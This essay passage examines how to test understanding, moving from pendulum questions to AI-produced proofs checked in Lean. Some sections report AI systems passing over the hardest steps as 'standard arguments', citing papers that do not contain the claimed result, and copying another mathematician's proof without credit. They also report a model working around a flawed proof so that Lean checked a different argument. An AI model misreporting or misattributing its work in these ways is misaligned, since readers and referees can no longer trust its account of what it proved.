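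A listener might ask, "If you hang up a 100-gram brass ball and a 200-gram one, stick the same small steel disc under each, and put a strong magnet beneath them that pulls both discs equally hard, do they still keep time with each other?" Someone who only repeats the result will wrongly say yes. The magnet adds the same pull to each ball, so the lighter one gets more extra pull per gram and swings faster.

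Arithmetic confirms this. A full swing, there and back, takes 2π√(L/a) seconds, where L is the length in metres and a is the downward pull, in newtons, on each kilogram of the ball. With gravity alone, a is 9.8, so both balls take 2.01 seconds. If the masses include the discs and the magnet pulls on each disc with a steady half a newton, a rises to 9.8 + 0.5/0.1 = 14.8 for the lighter ball and 9.8 + 0.5/0.2 = 12.3 for the heavier one, so they take 1.63 and 1.79 seconds.

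Answering that question takes two more of Hills's abilities: drawing the right conclusion in a changed case and explaining a similar but different event. It is hard to fake because the talk suggests a wrong answer. A lucky guesser may still get it right, so the examiner should ask a companion question with the opposite answer. "Take away the magnet and put both pendulums in a lift that is speeding up as it rises. Do they swing in time with each other now?" They do, because the lift's acceleration adds the same amount of pull to every kilogram. At 2.5 metres per second squared, a is 12.3 for both, and both take 1.79 seconds. Someone who has concluded from the magnet that any extra pull makes weight matter will get this wrong.

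A current chatbot would very probably answer all of these correctly. Its answers would be some evidence of understanding, but weaker evidence than the same answers from a schoolgirl, because physics textbooks have long contained pendulums in lifts and pendulums near electric charges. An examiner testing a machine should base the pair of questions on details of a new paper, so that nobody has yet written down the answers.

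People can also give the taught answer without believing it. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) repeats a story about a Harvard physics student who, facing a test of basic concepts, asked whether to answer as taught or according to how he or she usually thought about such things. A *why* question in familiar words invites the taught answer, while an unfamiliar case tends to show how the student usually thinks, because the student can't remember being told what to say.

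*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject as being able to give satisfactory answers to the questions in it, and notes that there are nearly always too many to ask. An examiner therefore has to sample, and the question time after a talk usually allows only a small sample. Suppose a speaker correctly answers ten questions drawn at random from all the possible ones. At the usual 95% confidence level, the examiner can conclude only that the speaker would get fewer than about 26% of all the questions wrong, since someone who got 26% wrong would still have about a 5% chance of giving ten right answers in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 5%, the speaker would have to get 59 in a row right.

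Explanations can reduce the number of questions an examiner needs to ask, because a speaker who correctly explains one answer has shown how to answer many similar questions. An examiner who hears that gravity's pull and the ball's resistance to moving cancel out doesn't need to ask about a 300-gram ball. This shortcut is usually safe with a human speaker, but with a language model it depends on the model following the rule it has just explained. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but didn't follow it.

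## Proving a new theorem and understanding it

A chatbot that summarises a paper, defines a concept or answers questions after a talk may be reusing something a person wrote. A system that proves a theorem nobody had proved before can't have looked the proof up. It may have found many of the pieces in its training text, but it still had to choose and combine them, so a new proof is better evidence about the system than a good summary. Whether anyone, machine or human, understands the theorem is a separate question, which mathematicians were debating long before AI systems could prove anything interesting.

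### Six colours and four

Six colours are always enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on a flat map where every country is in one piece, and it is easy to see why. A short counting argument shows that every such map has a country with at most five neighbours. If you set that country aside and colour the rest, its neighbours use at most five colours, so the sixth is free for it. You can colour the rest in the same way, setting aside one country at a time until six remain.

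Anyone who follows this proof can also apply it to a doughnut-shaped planet. The counting argument then shows only that some country has at most six neighbours, so the same reasoning proves that seven colours are enough.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map, but nobody has found an explanation of that kind. They showed that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries, then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. So there is no such smallest map, and therefore no map that needs five. The computer spent about 1,200 hours on the work, and *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, notes that no person can check it.

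The geometer William Thurston used this case in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) to explain what he thought mathematics was for. He thought the controversy over the computer proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people knew it was true but still wanted to understand it. He compared them to beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want a list of answers. He judged mathematicians by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics.

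Thurston also described what formal statements lose. A derivative can be thought of as the slope of a curve, a speed at one instant, or the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point. He remembered absorbing each of these as a new idea. Once someone writes them all as precise definitions, the differences between them start to disappear.

Some mathematicians saw their subject differently. Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, complained that Thurston, in answering their article, had steered the discussion away from the goal of getting proofs into the written record. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, point out that mathematicians as distinguished as Thurston who use computers describe their work in very different terms. These disagreements are about what to value most, and they don't remove the difference between the six-colour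 argument and the four-colour proof's 1,200 hours of computing.

A formal proof takes machine checking further. Its author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The kernel matches symbols by fixed rules, much as Searle imagined doing in his Chinese room, and nobody thinks it knows what a prime number is. Those rules make it reliable, since a step can't pass merely by looking obvious. But someone who knows only that the kernel accepted a proof knows that the theorem is true without knowing why.

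### The results of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. They estimated that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, and reported that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. In November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London put the share of papers with checkable code at about 45% in his post "...and the proof is checked in Lean".

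Early in November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" that Lean had certified the proof and human experts had gone through and understood it.

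On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis says that a certain function, which mathematicians can build from the prime numbers, equals zero only on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. It limits how unevenly the primes can be spread. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

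1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had run the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two separate tools had compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

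None of these steps requires anybody to follow the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) says that journals expect a referee to answer five questions about a paper, and that a proof assistant such as Lean answers one of them and part of another. It leaves open whether the exposition is adequate. The first readable guides to the Riemann proof reduced its central inequality to a list of hypotheses that they didn't prove. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000.

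Thurston had used Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of how mathematicians come to accept a result. Experts believed the proof because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. With the Riemann hypothesis, the order was reversed.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that such code lacks something a proof should have. They say a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because each of them could in principle check it alone. For that, people have to be able to understand the proof and share its ideas. Mathematicians have long treated formal proofs as the ideal behind their readable ones. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to a different ideal, in which a proof is intelligible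 and shareable and gives people insight.

The claim about taking someone's word is the weaker half of this argument. A mathematician who runs the checker on her own computer relies on software, as she relies on a thermometer, but not on Alpöge's honesty. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that mathematicians routinely trust colleagues for tools from outside their own field, and hardly any mathematicians have checked every theorem they cite. If somebody publishes a clear 300-page explanation next year, people will understand the result much better, but they won't have more reason to think that it was true in November. So the argument correctly describes what the Riemann code lacks, but it doesn't give a good reason to withhold the word "proof".

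In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, takes a position close to theirs. He thinks a proof that no person can properly explain is incomplete, even if software has verified it. "Incomplete" is a more helpful term than "empty triumph", which sounds final, because other people can complete the proof. His rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, which is stricter than the STOC video rule. He says a solution should go through five stages: someone finds it, checks it, explains it clearly, gets other mathematicians to absorb it, and finally fits it into the standard theory. He expects AI to speed up the early stages far more than the later ones.

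Several replies rely on that possibility. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of reactions, reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) defends releasing AI solutions that the researchers behind them haven't had time to digest, because other mathematicians can then work through them, find out which ideas are new to the literature, and take credit for the resulting papers. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which presents theorems that mathematicians proved with AI help, says a theorem's lasting value lies in its statement, its ideas and what it makes possible, but warns that code can be hard to work with when nobody understands its design. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember this as the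 moment when we realised AI had overtaken people.

Explanation can follow a proof quickly, as it did with the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, or it may not follow at all, as with the four-colour theorem. In the 1990s another team cut the four-colour proof's list of arrangements to 633, but the proof still needs a computer, and nobody can explain in a paragraph why four colours are enough.

### Reading a proof as a programmer reads code

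*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) offers a suggestion about what makes a proof hard to understand, drawing on a 1980s doctoral thesis about how a machine might come to understand a computer program. A programmer who sees a few lines that add up the numbers in a list, count them and divide the total by the count will recognize an average, and from then on treat those lines as a single step. Letovsky's software did something similar. It rewrote a program in a basic notation, searched it for patterns from a library, and replaced each match with a reference to the library. He hoped that the result would be shorter and easier to follow.

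A proof can be shortened by citing known theorems, whose content readers already have, and by naming anything it uses repeatedly. If a 20-line passage occurs ten times, it takes up 200 lines, but stating it once and citing it ten times takes about 30. Letovsky therefore suggests that an AI proof that gives no insight may have an equivalent version that does, and that someone could look for it by compressing the original. This is Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding as compression, with length measured relative to a library of results that mathematicians share.

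There is probably a good deal to compress. Alpöge has said he bets most of his own proof is unnecessary. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, found a systematic reason why AI proofs might be long. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what came earlier in the book, and compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's classic English translation. In Heath, 13% of citations are to the foundations (definitions, postulates and common notions), and the rest are to earlier propositions. For Opus, about 40% were to the foundations.

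Proposition 18 of Book V, for example, is the claim that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. Since 2 is to 3 as 4 is to 6, for instance, 5 is to 3 as 10 is to 6. Euclid supposes that the proposition is false and uses three earlier propositions to reach a contradiction. The AI proof verified the result directly from the definition of proportion, so the two proofs had no citation in common.

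The 40% overstates the difference, because Heath often leaves a basic principle unstated where a model spells it out. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same route as Heath's in finer or coarser steps. But the models still cited more distant results when Li's team counted only propositions. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference. In Letovsky's terms, the models keep unpacking what the library has already packed. That could be why their proofs read badly, though Li's team examined citations and didn't test readers.

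Shortness alone doesn't make a proof explanatory, since the list of 633 arrangements is much shorter than Appel and Haken's and explains no more. Tao warns that a proof can also be too smooth. When mathematicians write up their own work, they tend to leave signs of the hard parts, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have obviously rewritten several times. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down, and a polished AI version may remove them.

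### How well AI systems explain and credit their proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems ten research problems whose solutions the contributors have kept off the internet. Expert referees grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the June round, for seven of the problems, at least one of four systems produced a solution that satisfied the referees.

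The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes attributing a key claim to "standard arguments" or citing papers that didn't contain the result. One problem closely resembled another that its contributor had already solved in print, and three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof. Several solutions borrowed his terms, his labels and his phrasing, in places line by line, without citing him.

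By October the mathematics had improved more than the writing. In First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that combines several models, solved nine and cited adequately in seven, but a third of its answers had a negative average score for exposition. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) collects reports on a separate set of results. For one chapter, three reports found the proof sound but left novelty and attribution to be judged separately.

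A student who writes "by standard arguments" at the hardest point of a proof usually hasn't understood that step, though an expert may write the same thing because the step seems obvious to her. But the referees were experts, and they thought these steps needed an argument. The systems may also have had the argument and not presented it, since nobody has put as much effort into rewarding good explanations as correct proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers wants proofs to include the moves that led to their discovery, which people also commonly leave out of finished proofs.

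### When the checked proof isn't the written one

A Lean certificate does not prove that the accompanying paper is right, though people often treat it as if it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof, which falsely claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are never negative in that range. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument up in Lean. It returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a different argument from the one they had written.

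They attribute this to how the translation works. A model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the stated theorem. The process doesn't test whether the reasoning still matches the original, so a model that encounters a mistake has a strong incentive to work around it.

The written proof and the Lean version also differ in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time, and published it as a paper and a Lean version. At one point the paper bounds a certain number of derivatives (rates of change) of one function using four more derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses five more and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that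 the certificate covers the theorem and a referee still has to check the paper, though they don't say that the written proof is wrong. A reader who wants to know why the theorem is true depends on the paper, which Lean hasn't checked.

### Whether the system understands what it proved

Someone who judges by performance will be impressed, with good reason. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A computer that had tried a trillion a second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10²⁹. Lean rejects invalid steps, but it doesn't identify valid steps that lead nowhere, so something in the system must have been picking out promising moves. Trial and error with a checker can't explain the proof, just as stored conversations couldn't explain Turing's examination.

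How much a new result shows about a model's understanding depends on the kind of result and how it was obtained. According to *Quanta Magazine*, as relayed in Torres's digest, the Riemann proof came from months of repeated work with Claude, guided by an expert, so the question is whether Claude and Alpöge together understand it. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. About a fifth of them were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues, and a counterexample can settle a conjecture without explaining why it is false. For example, someone can find an odd number in a list that was supposed to contain only even numbers without knowing why it is there.

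A new theorem doesn't change Searle's argument, because he already granted his machine perfect answers. Lean's kernel even supports one of his points, since it checks proofs flawlessly by their form. But new theorems make it harder to hold the view that a language model is more like a library than a librarian. A defender of that view can say that the pieces all came from people and only the arrangement is new, as with the system that carried over an earlier proof, but the same is true of many human theorems.

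People who care about how a system produces its answers have little to go on, because present methods can't trace a model's computation through anything as long as a research proof. The shape of a proof offers a hint. The six-colour argument is like EQUATION, because one short idea covers every map, while a proof by thousands of separate cases is more like LOOK-UP. But a mathematician can find a clumsy proof of something she understands well, and a model might do the same. Follow-up questions would tell us more. Here are three for the polynomial that Bastounis and colleagues used:

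| Task | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find where a hypothesis matters | Why must x be at least −1? | Below −1 the factor x + 1 is negative; for example, p(−2) = −9 |
| Generalise the theorem | What else does the same argument prove? | Any square multiplied by x + 1 is never negative in that range |
| Spot a flawed variant | What is wrong with the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)²? | At x = 0 their product is −1, but p(0) = 1 |

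A system that can run Lean could partly fake the first of these by deleting a hypothesis, rerunning the checker and reporting whether the proof still works. That shows whether this proof uses the hypothesis, but not whether the theorem is false without it, so the examiner should insist on a counterexample such as x = −2.

A question of this kind already exists for the Riemann hypothesis. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has much the same symmetry as Riemann's zeta function but no matching connection to the primes, and some of its zeros lie off the critical line. Any correct proof of the hypothesis must therefore use something that their function lacks. An examiner could ask Claude where in the 17 million lines the argument would fail for that function, and why. A good answer would probably help mathematicians as well.

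The systems that carried an earlier proof over to a new setting were generalising, though only by a short distance and with the original as a guide. Systems have also found flaws. GPT-6 Astra found the discrepancy between four and five derivatives in about three and a half minutes, after Bastounis's group told it which lemma worried them. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres records that about eight hours later several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find. To judge how much such a success shows, someone would also have to give the models sound proofs and count the false alarms.

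All of these tasks begin with a theorem that somebody has already stated. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academic research, says he thinks the harder work often comes before that. His second-best theorem, he says, was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts in which he could state it. Abouzaid and colleagues agree that this work matters at least as much as proving, and say they don't yet have a concrete way to test whether AI systems can do it.
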